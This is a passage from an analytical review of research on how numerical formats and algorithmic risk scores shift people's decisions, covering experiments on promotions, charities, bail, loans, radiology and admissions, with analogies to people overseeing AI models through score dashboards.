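The researchers asked 2,000 people recruited through Prolific to imagine promoting one of two software engineers. Employee A had a 95% chance of advancing through the company ("almost certain") and a 70% chance of staying ("likely"). Employee B had an 80% chance of advancing ("very good chance") and a 90% chance of staying ("highly likely"). The researchers chose these phrases using an earlier survey of the probabilities people associate with them, and told participants which percentage each one stood for.

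| What appeared as a number | Share choosing A, the employee likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Showing only the chance of advancing as a number raised A's share of choices by 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on which of the two matched displays is the comparison. Showing only the chance of staying as a number lowered A's share by 6 to 11 points.

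The weighted rule gives a rough idea of how this affects individuals. A leads by 15 percentage points on advancing and trails by 20 on staying, so a person following the rule chooses A only if they give a point of advancement more than 20/15, or about 1.33, times the weight of a point of retention. If everyone followed the rule exactly, about 30% of people would have weighted advancement that heavily when the formats matched, 44% when only advancement had a number, and 22% when only retention did. Real choices are noisier, but the calculation shows that a moderate change in weights can change the choices of people close to the threshold without affecting anyone else's.

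The baseline is slightly uncertain. The 4.8-point difference between the two matched displays could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the data are also compatible with a true difference of 10 points. The weakest of the comparisons, between showing two numbers and showing a number for retention alone, has a p-value of 0.03.

Even with a baseline, the shift could come from people giving less weight to the attribute without a number. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that people may neglect whatever is hard to compare.

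### Choices with money at stake

The promotion choices were hypothetical, so the researchers also ran a hiring task with real pay. Each of 1,000 participants hired one of two Prolific workers and earned 5 cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. Participants saw the workers' results on two other games, but not their trivia scores. One game involved rotating shapes in the mind (called the Math Game), and the other involved judging angles. Each worker had outscored the other on one of the games. One game's scores appeared as numbers and the other's as bars.

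When the Math Game scores were shown as numbers, 66.5% of people hired the worker who was better at that game, compared with 54.5% when the angles scores were shown as numbers. The Math Game was the better predictor of trivia performance, so people who saw the angles scores as numbers hired worse workers on average and earned 6% less, or about 26 cents instead of 28.

This result is clear evidence that the format can lead people into a mistake. The hotel choices can't show that, because nobody can say which hotel is the right one. But this result is a less clear case of a weight effect, because the number could have changed how well participants thought each game predicted trivia. They were trying to earn a bonus and had no reason to value mental rotation for itself, so the weight they gave each game should have depended on that belief.

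Choosing between charities comes closer to a trade-off between things people value for their own sake. In two university laboratories and a Chicago storefront, 701 people chose which of two environmental charities would receive $1 from the researchers. One charity had a better rating for accountability and finance, and the other had a better rating for culture and community. The first charity won 56.7% of the choices when the accountability rating was shown as a number and 41.4% when the culture rating was. Among 602 adults chosen to resemble the US population, the shares were 56.0% and 25.9%.

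Chang and colleagues also tested the charity choice on people who didn't know they were in an experiment, using Facebook and Instagram advertisements that invited users to vote on which charity should get $1,000. They had hoped for 1,000 voters but got 236 in three weeks. The better-run charity won 48.3% of votes when accountability was shown as a number and 35.6% when culture was. This gap was close to the one in the laboratories, but there were too few voters to rule out chance (p = 0.065).

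### Did people misjudge the attribute without a number?

The researchers tested whether people misread the stars, bars and words, since that could produce all these results. For example, a rise from $100 to $400 might look bigger than a rise from one cash symbol to four. They asked participants what values they took the symbols and words to mean. The typical answers were slightly too high in some experiments and slightly too low in others, so misreading would not have favoured the numbers consistently.

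They then tested the idea directly by having 1,600 people choose between two conference sites, one better connected and the other more sustainable. One attribute appeared as numbers and the other as bars. Before choosing, half the participants compared the gap between the numbers with the gap between the bars. The gaps were equal, and 77.6% of them said so, while 15.6% thought the numerical gap was larger and 6.8% thought it was smaller.

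Across the whole experiment, 80.0% of people chose the better-connected site when connectedness was shown as a number, and 51.2% did when sustainability was. Making the comparison first did not reliably reduce this shift. For misjudged gaps to explain all of it, about nine in ten of the people who thought the numerical gap was larger would have had to choose differently because of it. A change in how much weight people gave each attribute more plausibly explains most of the shift.

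However, people can agree that two gaps are the same size and still trust one set of scores more. If people rely more on a number than a bar because the number seems better founded, that would be a belief effect. Chang and colleagues name trust as a question for future research.

### Importance, memory, precision and familiarity

People might also infer that an attribute matters because it is given as a number, as when a restaurant guide lists travel times in minutes. Chang and colleagues showed 500 people the layout of a restaurant listing, with blanks in place of the values, and asked whether cost or distance mattered more. When the layout indicated that cost would appear in dollars, 72.4% chose cost, compared with 76.4% when it would appear as symbols. The number did not make cost seem more important, though participants had not yet seen any restaurants.

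This result doesn't count against a weight effect, because people can change the weight they give an attribute without changing their rating of its importance, as they did in Fischer's experiments.

Better memory for numbers explains little, if any, of the effect. People who had just chosen a hotel correctly recalled 93.3% of the values they had seen as numbers and 91.7% of those they had seen as symbols. Differences in how well someone remembered the two attributes did not predict which hotel they chose. However, most people remembered both equally well, so a link would have been hard to detect.

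The apparent precision of a number also doesn't seem to matter much. In a 1,600-person experiment on restaurants, some people saw exact figures, such as $35 for a main course, and others saw ranges, such as $25 to $45. Choices shifted by about 20 points in both cases.

Familiarity can't explain the result of the intern experiment in the table, where participants saw one grade as a letter and the other as a range of percentages. An A is about as familiar as "93–97%", but 83.8% chose the candidate who was better at management when the management grade was a percentage range, compared with 68.9% when it was a letter. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, because the shift was still 28 points when people had to look at two proposals for a park for at least ten seconds before choosing.

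Dislike of ambiguity is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Chang and colleagues argue against it because the effect persisted when they gave people a key, such as one stating that a sustainability score of 5 meant "excellent" and 3 meant "moderate". But most written evidence has no key. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found in *Words or Numbers?* that uncertainty about what a verbal probability means affects decisions even after accounting for people translating it into the wrong number. The overseer who reads that model B "mostly admits" when it doesn't know something has no key either, so ambiguity could add to any effect of the number itself.

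### Comparison fluency

Chang and colleagues favour an explanation based on comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to use a piece of information to judge differences between options. A person can compare 95% with 80% by subtracting, but to compare "almost certain" with "a very good chance", they have to turn each phrase into a quantity or go by feel, even with a key on the screen. The researchers propose adding comparison fluency to the three factors in general evaluability theory, because the format still mattered when their experiments held those three constant.

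If ease of comparison is responsible, numbers that are hard to compare should have less influence. The researchers tested this by asking 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a new park. One would benefit the community more, and the other was more efficient. On each attribute, the better proposal scored 75 out of 100 and the other scored 25. Some people saw these scores as awkward but equivalent fractions, 51/68 and 23/92.

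| Form of the numbers | Chose the more beneficial park when benefit was the number | Chose it when efficiency was the number | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/100 and 25/100 | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 points |
| 51/68 and 23/92 | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 points |

With the awkward fractions, people leaned slightly toward the park that was better on the attribute shown as a bar. This reversal did not recur in a second experiment, which used scores of 75 and 90. In that experiment, awkward fractions reduced the shift from about 34 points to 25, which supports the general idea, but most of the effect remained.

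A person who doesn't work out that 51/68 is three quarters also knows less about the park than someone who sees 75/100, so part of the change may come from people being less sure of the scores.

In two further experiments, participants rated how comfortable, confident and at ease they felt using each piece of information. They found the numbers easier to use, and those who found an attribute easier to use were more likely to choose the option that was better on it. But adjusting for these ratings reduced the shift only from 29.5 to 25.6 points in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so the feeling of ease accounts for about 13% of the effect in the first and 18% in the second. Even these figures may be too high, because people gave the ratings after choosing and may have been partly justifying their choices. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that several causes are probably at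 work and that they cannot separate how easy a comparison feels from how easy it is.

Some options can also be harder to compare than others even when everything about them is given in numbers. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) develops measures of how hard it is to weigh an option's advantages against its disadvantages, and tests them on choices such as phone plans with different device costs and monthly fees. In choices between payments at different times, people contradicted their own earlier answers between 16% and nearly 30% of the time, depending on how hard the trade-off was by these measures. A dashboard that gives every value a number could therefore still favour the values whose numbers are easiest to compare.

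### Comfort with numbers and skill with them

People who are good at mathematics might seem less likely to overuse a number. The 602 adults in the national charity experiment answered four mathematical questions and got an average of 1.25 right. They also rated their comfort with numbers on a six-point scale, including how good they were at working out a 15% tip.

Skill with numbers made no reliable difference to the effect, but comfort with numbers did. Each extra point of comfort went with a shift about 10 points larger (p = 0.005), and this hardly changed when the researchers took skill into account. They also divided people into above-average and below-average groups on each measure. The format shifted choices by 42 points among people who were comfortable with numbers but less skilled, and by 20 points among those who were skilled but less comfortable. The second group was too small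 to show whether its shift was more than chance.

The link between comfort with numbers and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for education, gender, race and region. But they could not assign comfort at random, so a related trait may explain the link. If the result extends to overseers, a person who enjoys working with evaluation data could be more affected than a colleague who avoids spreadsheets when safety is the only attribute shown as a score, regardless of which of them is better at statistics.

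### Numbers that add no information

Chang and colleagues replaced one format with another. In the earlier *Specification Seeking* (2009), Hsee, Yang and colleagues studied the effect of giving people a number about a product they can already judge for themselves. In one study, people chose between two digital cameras after seeing a photograph attributed to each. PCR's *The bigger the number, the more think it is the best* (2008) reports that the participants were students at a Chinese university, and that the researchers made both photographs from the same picture, editing one to be sharper and the other to have more vivid colours.

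Time's *Swaying Shoppers* reports that 26% of students chose the sharper camera when they had only the photographs and a description of them. When other students also learned that it had 4 megapixels and its rival had 2, 75% chose it. The students knew that they would never print a photograph larger than the samples, so they could already see all the extra sharpness they would get.

The unit also affected people's choices. When the researchers gave the resolution as the number of dots along the picture's diagonal, 51% chose the sharper camera. Doubling the number of pixels in a picture of the same shape multiplies the dots along its diagonal by only √2, or about 1.4, so the same difference in resolution became a smaller ratio. A developer who can choose the unit for reporting a safety result may similarly influence how large a difference appears.

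The students might have inferred from the megapixels that the camera was better in ways the photographs didn't show, which would be a belief effect. Another of the studies makes that explanation less plausible. *We've got your number* (2008), a press release about the research, explains that the participants produced the specifications themselves, based on their own experience of the products. The numbers could not have told them anything new, yet they still influenced their preferences. Similarly, an overseer who rated two models' honesty as 5 and 8 out of 10 from her own impressions might give honesty more weight afterwards, although she would have learned nothing about either model.

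Hsee and colleagues also found that specifications affected which product people chose more than how much they liked it. People who chose the product with the higher specification didn't necessarily enjoy it more. This fits the idea that numbers influence people most while they are comparing options.

### Simple choices and more complicated ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from people choosing between two options that differ on two attributes. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants took online surveys for about 30 to 60 cents each, usually spending a few minutes on an imaginary decision. The results were repeated often enough that a fluke is very unlikely, but the same team ran all 21 experiments, so they could still share a problem in its methods.

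Adding a third option can also change which of two options people choose. In the attraction effect, the third option is clearly worse than one of the originals but not clearly worse than the other, and people become more likely to choose the original that beats it. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that this effect is large when people see numbers or graphs of numbers but has rarely appeared with pictures of objects or the objects themselves. When an overseer compares three models on a dashboard, their choice might therefore depend on which weak model appears beside the two serious candidates, as well as on which values have scores.

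The attribute without a number was also unusually simple in these experiments. It was a word, a grade, a row of symbols or a bar, and the researchers had matched it to a particular value. Chang and colleagues didn't test longer evidence, such as the ten pages of testers' notes about honesty that an overseer might have. Such notes are harder to compare than two bars, which could strengthen the effect of a safety score, but they may also contain a vivid story about an invented court case, which could weaken it.

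In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making*, Milkman, one of the researchers, describes the result as a finding about a culture in which people are used to seeing scores for everything from restaurants to newborn babies. People with less experience of ratings might respond differently.

Moral choices could be another exception. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may find it distasteful to put numbers on some moral trade-offs and may rely more on words. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* offers little support for this. It found that describing outcomes as "100%" certain, instead of saying that they "will" happen, made people more willing to kill in all seven moral dilemmas tested. In the footbridge case, where a person can save several lives by pushing someone to their death, the share willing to do it rose from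 35.5% to 43.3%. But "100%" may have sounded more certain than "will", and the study did not ask people to weigh a moral value expressed as a number against one that was not.

None of the 21 experiments presented a number as the output of an AI system. The numbers described prices, grades, assessments and game results, so participants had no reason to wonder how an algorithm produced them or how often it was wrong.

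## Does an algorithm's score change people's weights or only their beliefs?

Green and Chen tested whether a risk score can change people's weights as well as their beliefs, and they describe their results as the first direct evidence that it can. Their 2,140 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, not judges or loan officers, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed or denied a loan.

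### The experiment

Green and Chen assigned 1,040 participants to bail cases and 1,100 to applications for government home-improvement loans. Each case was a profile with seven facts, based on a real defendant or borrower. The bail profiles included age, alleged offence and prior arrests, while the loan profiles included income, credit score and interest rate. Green and Chen told participants that risk was one consideration among several. Jailing a defendant prevents a missed court date or a new arrest but takes away the defendant's liberty. Rejecting an applicant avoids a possible default but works against the aim of helping people on low incomes.

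In each setting, about half the participants saw the algorithm's risk score beside the profile and half did not. Three quarters of each group were deciders, who each chose whether to jail or release 30 defendants, or to approve or reject 30 applicants. The rest were predictors, who estimated the risk in 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100% and made no decisions.

Green and Chen used the predictors' answers to estimate what the deciders believed about risk. Asking the deciders to estimate risk themselves would have made all of them think about it, including those without a score, and could have hidden the effect that Green and Chen were looking for. If the predictors who saw the score put a certain applicant's risk at 30% on average, Green and Chen took 30% to be the perceived risk for every decider who saw the score with that applicant. Each average came from about 18 predictions.

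The score improved the predictions in both settings. In loans, it also lowered the average predicted risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% of these borrowers who had defaulted. If deciders had lowered their estimates in the same way and cared about risk as much as before, they should have rejected fewer people. They rejected 22.1% of applicants without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

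### The regression

Green and Chen fitted this equation to the decisions in each setting:

log-odds of a negative decision = a + b × R + c × S + d × R × S

A negative decision means jailing the defendant or rejecting the applicant. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). R is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and S is 1 if the decider saw the score and 0 otherwise. The full equation also allows for harsher participants, cases that attract harsher decisions, and changes over the course of the task. If the score affects decisions only by changing beliefs, R already includes its whole effect, so c and d should both be zero.

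For loans, a was −4.15, b was 0.60, c was 0.74 and d was 0.05. If an applicant's perceived risk is 30%, R is 3. Without the score, the log-odds of rejection are −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35, which is a probability of 8.7%. With the score, they are −4.15 + 0.74 + (0.60 + 0.05) × 3 = −1.46, which is a probability of 18.8%. According to the equation, people who perceived a 30% risk were about twice as likely to reject the applicant if they had seen the score.

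| Perceived risk | Jailed, no score | Jailed, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In bail cases, the score made people more lenient toward defendants who seemed low-risk and harsher toward those who seemed high-risk. Each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of jail by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. In loan cases, the score instead made people harsher at every level of perceived risk. The odds of rejection roughly doubled, while the effect of each extra ten points hardly changed.

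Green and Chen simulated decisions on more than 4,000 other loan applicants to see how much this mattered. The simulated rejection rate was 22.2% with no score, 14.9% if the score changed only people's beliefs, and 23.2% if it also changed how they used those beliefs. By this estimate, the change in how people used their beliefs cancelled all the extra lending that better predictions would have produced. In the bail simulation, the same kind of change reduced jailing overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants thought Black defendants were riskier on average, so the greater leniency at low risk helped fewer of them.

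#### Which pattern looks like a change of weight?

Under the weighted rule, a person who gives risk more weight relative to liberty should switch from release to jail at a lower perceived risk. The switching point is the perceived risk at which the equation makes both decisions equally likely. In bail cases, it barely moved, from about 46% without the score to 45% with it. In loan cases, it fell from about 69% to 52%.

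So the loan result looks much more like a change in the terms of the trade-off than a change in people's weights. In the bail result, the score could still have led people to give risk more weight relative to other differences between defendants. But the same pattern would appear if the score only made people more consistent. If someone jails anyone above 45% risk but often misjudges who is above it, their decisions will change less sharply with risk than those of someone who applies the same rule reliably.

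Participants who saw the score did not report caring more about risk. After deciding, participants divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan officer should value each. In the loan decisions, those without the score gave the applicant's likelihood of repaying 41.0 points and those with it gave 39.3, a difference that was not reliable. Participants who had seen the score also expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that people did not notice the change in their own decisions. This is plausible, since Fischer had already found that ratings of importance can fail to reflect real changes in weight, but participants would also have answered this way if their weights had not changed.

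### Did the deciders believe what the predictors believed?

The loan result depends on the assumption that the deciders' beliefs fell as far as the predictors' did, and there are reasons to doubt it. Predictors could earn up to $1 on top of their $3 fee for accurate estimates, so they had good reason to study the score. They also answered on the same percentage scale as the score, which makes anchoring likely. Deciders received a flat fee and never had to state a percentage.

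If the deciders had ignored the score, their rejection rate would have stayed at about 22%, as it did, while the predictors' estimates would still have fallen by 14 points. The equation would then pair the old decisions with the new, lower estimates, and people would appear to have become harsher. The fitted numbers are close to this. At the average perceived risk, which was 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it, the equation gives a rejection probability of about 14% in both conditions.

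Green and Chen consider this objection in an appendix. They accept that the score might have influenced deciders less than predictors, but argue that this can't explain their results. The score lowered the predicted risk of 92.3% of applicants, yet almost half of those applicants were more likely to be rejected when deciders saw the score. Beliefs could explain this only if the score lowered predictors' estimates and raised deciders' estimates for the same applicants, which Green and Chen consider implausible.

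This reply is weaker than it looks because there were only about 40 decisions on each applicant in each condition, so an applicant's rejection rate could easily differ by several points between conditions through chance. Even if the score had not affected the deciders, about half the applicants would have had a higher rejection rate with it.

Another of their results is better evidence that deciders used the score. For each additional point that an applicant's predicted risk fell, deciders were about 0.4 percentage points less likely to reject that applicant. But rejections were higher than expected whatever the change in predicted risk. Even an applicant whose predicted risk fell by 10 points was, on average, 2.8 points more likely to be rejected. If deciders had simply moved half as far as predictors, rejections would still have fallen, though by less than expected.

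A narrower version of the objection remains. Deciders may have used the scores to compare applicants without accepting that applicants in general were safer than they had thought. Knowing that one applicant scored 10% and another 40% can be enough to decide who should get a loan. Predictors needed more than a comparison, because they had to give a figure for each applicant.

Deciders may also have shared the predictors' beliefs but changed their idea of what counts as a high risk. A perceived risk of 30% was below average without the score but above average with it, because the average had fallen to 24.3%. Someone who rejects the riskiest fifth of applicants, whatever their actual risk, would reject about as many people in both conditions. Because perceived risks were lower with the score, the equation would show a sharp increase in harshness. This would be a real change in how people responded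 to a given risk, but it would come from comparing applicants with one another, not from deciding that defaults matter more than helping people on low incomes. Similarly, if the overseer always rejects the least safe fifth of models, a test that makes every model look safer will not lead her to release more of them.

### Could more agreement explain the bail result?

Average perceived risk hardly changed in the bail cases (40.6% without the score and 38.9% with it), so the objection about lower estimates matters less there. The steeper curve has a different weakness, because the equation gives every decider the average belief about a defendant, although individual deciders must have disagreed. Seeing the same score may have brought their beliefs closer together, which alone would make the curve steeper.

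To see why, suppose that everyone jails a defendant whose risk they personally put above 45%, with or without the score. Suppose also that people's estimates of each defendant's risk follow a bell curve around the average estimate, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points without the score and 19 with it. If the average estimate for a defendant is 60%, some people will still put the risk below 45% and release the defendant. Fewer people will do so with the score, because their estimates are closer together.

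| | Jailed at 30% average risk | Jailed at 60% average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example, wide disagreement | 30% | 70% |
| Invented example, narrower disagreement | 21% | 79% |
| Green and Chen's fit, no score | 28% | 70% |
| Green and Chen's fit, score shown | 22% | 79% |

The invented example almost reproduces the bail result, although nobody in it changes the weight they give to risk. The two standard deviations were chosen to fit that result, but they are not extreme. Green and Chen report that predictions about the same case had a standard deviation of about 22 points, averaged across people with and without the score. Comparing the two groups' standard deviations would help test this explanation.

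The appendix also considers whether the score made each person more confident in their own estimate. Green and Chen agree that greater confidence could produce the bail pattern. They reject this explanation mainly because it doesn't fit the loan pattern, where being more certain that an applicant is safe should not make rejection more likely. They also found that the score did not reliably change participants' reported confidence. However, people can agree with each other more without any of them feeling more confident. Self-reports may also be unreliable here, since Green and Chen found in an earlier experiment that participants could not effectively evaluate the accuracy of their own predictions or the risk assessment's.

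Using the loan result to defend the bail result also assumes that the score affected people in the same way in both settings. Green and Chen say they don't know why the patterns differ, but they suggest that people already think about risk when deciding on bail, so the score strengthened a habit, whereas in loan decisions it prompted a concern that had been weaker.

Two further explanations in the appendix are that the score added random noise to decisions, and that it changed what people believed about the benefits of a loan. Noise is unlikely, because decisions moved in a consistent direction. Green and Chen see little reason for a risk estimate to lower people's opinion of a loan's benefits enough to offset such a large fall in perceived risk. But participants who saw the score also read about how the algorithm worked and what it predicted, and they may have concluded that the government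 wanted them to focus on defaults. If so, the effect could come as much from that introduction as from the number on each profile.

Green and Chen repeated an earlier trial of the bail experiment to check whether the pandemic had changed people's behaviour. They recruited 240 participants in December 2019 and 250 in May 2020 to judge the same 100 defendants. Jailing rates for individual defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two trials, and how decisions depended on perceived risk and the score did not reliably change. The bail pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But both trials estimated deciders' beliefs from other people's responses, so the repetition does not address the objections about those beliefs. It also did not include loans.

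### When departing from a score feels like a loss

Green and Chen's participants had nobody to answer to, so the fear of blame for going against an algorithm, which McLaughlin and Spiess model, can't have influenced them much. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same behaviour follows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they are loss-averse, so a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size.

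McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action sets the reference point. Suppose an algorithm recommends jail, wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, and losses count double. If the judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the outcome is worse than if the judge had followed the recommendation, so it counts as a loss of 2. If the defendant does nothing wrong, the judge has avoided a wrongful jailing and gains 1. The judge will release the defendant only if

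2 × p ≤ 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the judge's own estimate of the risk. The threshold is therefore one third, the same as in the earlier example with blame. In general, if losses count λ times as much as gains, loss aversion has the same effect as an extra penalty of λ − 1 times the ordinary cost of the mistake.

In one version of the model for bare risk scores, the extra penalty for a wrongful release is proportional to the score, and the extra penalty for a wrongful jailing is proportional to 100% minus the score. If the maximum of each penalty equals the ordinary cost of a mistake, the judge's threshold for jailing is (2 − score) / 3. A score of 20% raises the threshold to 60%, and a score of 80% lowers it to 40%.

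This fits the bail pattern well. People would be more lenient when the score is low and harsher when it is high, but the risk at which they switch, averaged over all defendants, would not have to change.

The loan pattern is harder to explain this way, because most applicants had low perceived risks and the score should have made people more willing to approve them. The model fits the pattern better if only one kind of mistake carries a penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest this could happen in real institutions because a bad loan or a crime by a released defendant is visible, while nobody finds out that a rejected applicant would have repaid. But if the penalty grows with the score, people should become only slightly harsher toward the safest applicants and much harsher toward the riskiest, whereas in Green and Chen's fit the odds of rejection roughly doubled for both.

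The penalty in the main model applies only to mistakes, so it has no effect on someone who is certain about a case and the most effect on someone who is unsure. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a version in which people dislike departing from the recommendation even when doing so turns out well, so they might follow advice they know to be wrong. An experimenter could tell the two versions apart by including cases where the right answer is obvious and the algorithm is mistaken.

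### A score made from facts that people can already see

One way to avoid estimating people's beliefs is to give them a score that contains no new facts. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, describe a trial that did this with 1,185 older patients in California who were choosing real insurance plans for prescription drugs. Some patients used an online tool that listed every plan with its estimated yearly cost to them and its official quality rating in stars. Others used the same tool with one more column, an "expert score" out of 100. The score was a weighted average of cost and stars, which both groups could see, and both lists started with the highest-scoring plan at the top. (A third group got only reminders and links to public resources.)

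People could learn from the score how an expert would trade cost against quality, but nothing more about a plan's actual cost or quality. In *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), the same researchers used the trial to estimate how much people would pay for each feature of a plan. People who followed the expert advice were willing to pay 37% less for an extra star and 14% less for the most popular brand than people who had only the information about the plans.

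This is closer to a weight effect than anything in Green and Chen's experiment, and people were spending their own money. But people valued stars less even though stars were part of the score, so the score didn't simply give more weight to what it measured. If it had only made people care more about cost, their willingness to pay for stars and for the brand should have fallen by the same proportion. Their willingness to pay for stars fell more, which suggests that they also adopted some of the expert's view of how much a star is worth.

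Bundorf and colleagues interpret the change as people learning about their own preferences. Someone who has never compared drug plans may not know how much a plan's star rating matters to them, and may reasonably let the score guide them. The same could happen with an AI dashboard that combines safety, honesty and helpfulness into an overall score. Whoever chose the formula would have chosen the weights, and an overseer unsure of her own might adopt them.

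The trial's tool also labelled the three highest-scoring plans as recommended, so the labels, rather than the scores, may have caused some of the effect. The 14% and 37% figures depend on the researchers' model of how people choose plans. The patients came from a wealthy area, and those who enrolled were healthier and used online medical records more than those who did not.

### Asking the same person for a belief and a decision

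A newer design measures beliefs directly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of the probability that each condition was present. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In one version, each radiologist saw the same patients with and without the AI estimate, at least two weeks apart.

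These answers make it possible to look for a weight effect in one person's responses to one case. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist recommends follow-up when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed disease

where p is the radiologist's own probability. If missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever p is above 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A radiologist who puts the probability at 15% on both occasions, but recommends follow-up only when the AI estimate is on the screen, has changed the threshold without changing the belief. One such case could be carelessness, but a consistent pattern over many patients would be hard to explain by beliefs.

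Agarwal and colleagues' main findings are about beliefs. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists adjusted their own estimates toward the AI's, but gave the AI's too little influence relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based partly on the same X-ray. Experimenters therefore can't assume that people who see a score believe it.

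Asking for a probability each time makes people think about probability even when they have no AI estimate, which is the problem Green and Chen wanted to avoid. If the radiologists' thresholds stayed the same, the question itself might have hidden an effect. An experimenter could instead let people make all their decisions, then show them some of the cases again and ask what they had believed about the risk. The question could no longer influence the decisions, but people might adjust their stated beliefs to justify their choices.

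## Do professionals respond to scores in the same way?

Green and Chen's participants were laypeople whose answers had no real consequences. Professionals who see scores at work have training and more information about each case, and they must answer to others for their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied admissions officers at a highly selective American university. The officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with an algorithm's score from 1 to 10. Changing the score made little difference to who got in.

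### Two scores for the same applicant

The score showed how likely the applicant was to be admitted, based on the university's past decisions. The researchers built two models in the same way, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. These scores differed by about 2 points on average. The researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

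Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This gap of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It also didn't grow steadily with the difference between the two scores, as we would expect if officers were following the score.

Lee and colleagues calculate that the true effect is unlikely to be larger than about one percentage point. But one point matters at a university that admits so few people, because it would raise an applicant's chance from 4% to 5%, a 25% increase. The experiment therefore shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out a modest influence.

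The officers may have given the score little weight. Or they may have taken it seriously but ignored differences of a point or two, since the university had presented it as a rough guide to which applications deserved early or extra attention. Lee and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The experiment also doesn't test whether seeing a score changes how much weight officers give to other factors, because every officer saw one. Suppose seeing any score, high or low, leads officers to give more weight to grades and less to recommendation letters, which the models had not used. This would happen with either model's score, so the two groups would still have similar admission rates.

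The score also predicted the university's whole decision, not one value that officers had to trade off against others. The equivalent for the overseer would be a number showing how often her company had approved models like A. If changing that number slightly didn't change her decision, she still wouldn't know whether seeing a safety score makes her care less about honesty.

### Bail hearings with and without a score

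From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of showing court officials a risk score by withholding it in some cases. After an arrest, an official decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. If the case number ended in an even digit, the official received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime. The tool also flags a raised risk of violence. The printout ended by recommending either a signature bond or cash bail, but the official could ignore this advice.

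*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect, but an average can stay the same when officials become harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same early results to compare the officials' decisions with the tool's recommendations.

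| Cases | Signature bond, no printout | Signature bond, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |

The printout raised agreement with the tool from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%, but it did not make the officials' decisions more accurate.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, found the same kind of shift in the full data. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. The printout made no reliable difference to new crimes, missed court dates or days in jail. Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail changes the behaviour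 of only about one arrested person in twenty.

The trial is good evidence that a printout changes decisions. Officials became more lenient when the tool recommended leniency and harsher when it didn't. This resembles the pattern in Green and Chen's bail cases and is just as hard to interpret, because officials may have learned something about the defendant's risk, given risk more weight, or followed the recommendation. The recommendation reflected the county's policies and tolerance for risk, so an official who followed it would have adopted the county's weights. The prosecution and defence also saw the printout and may have argued their cases differently as a result.

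The comparison could also have missed a lasting change in weights. The trial randomised cases, not officials, so an official who started to think more about risk after reading several printouts might have kept doing so in cases without one. Imai and colleagues assume that a printout in one case did not affect decisions in others, and they report evidence for this assumption.

### Young defendants in Virginia

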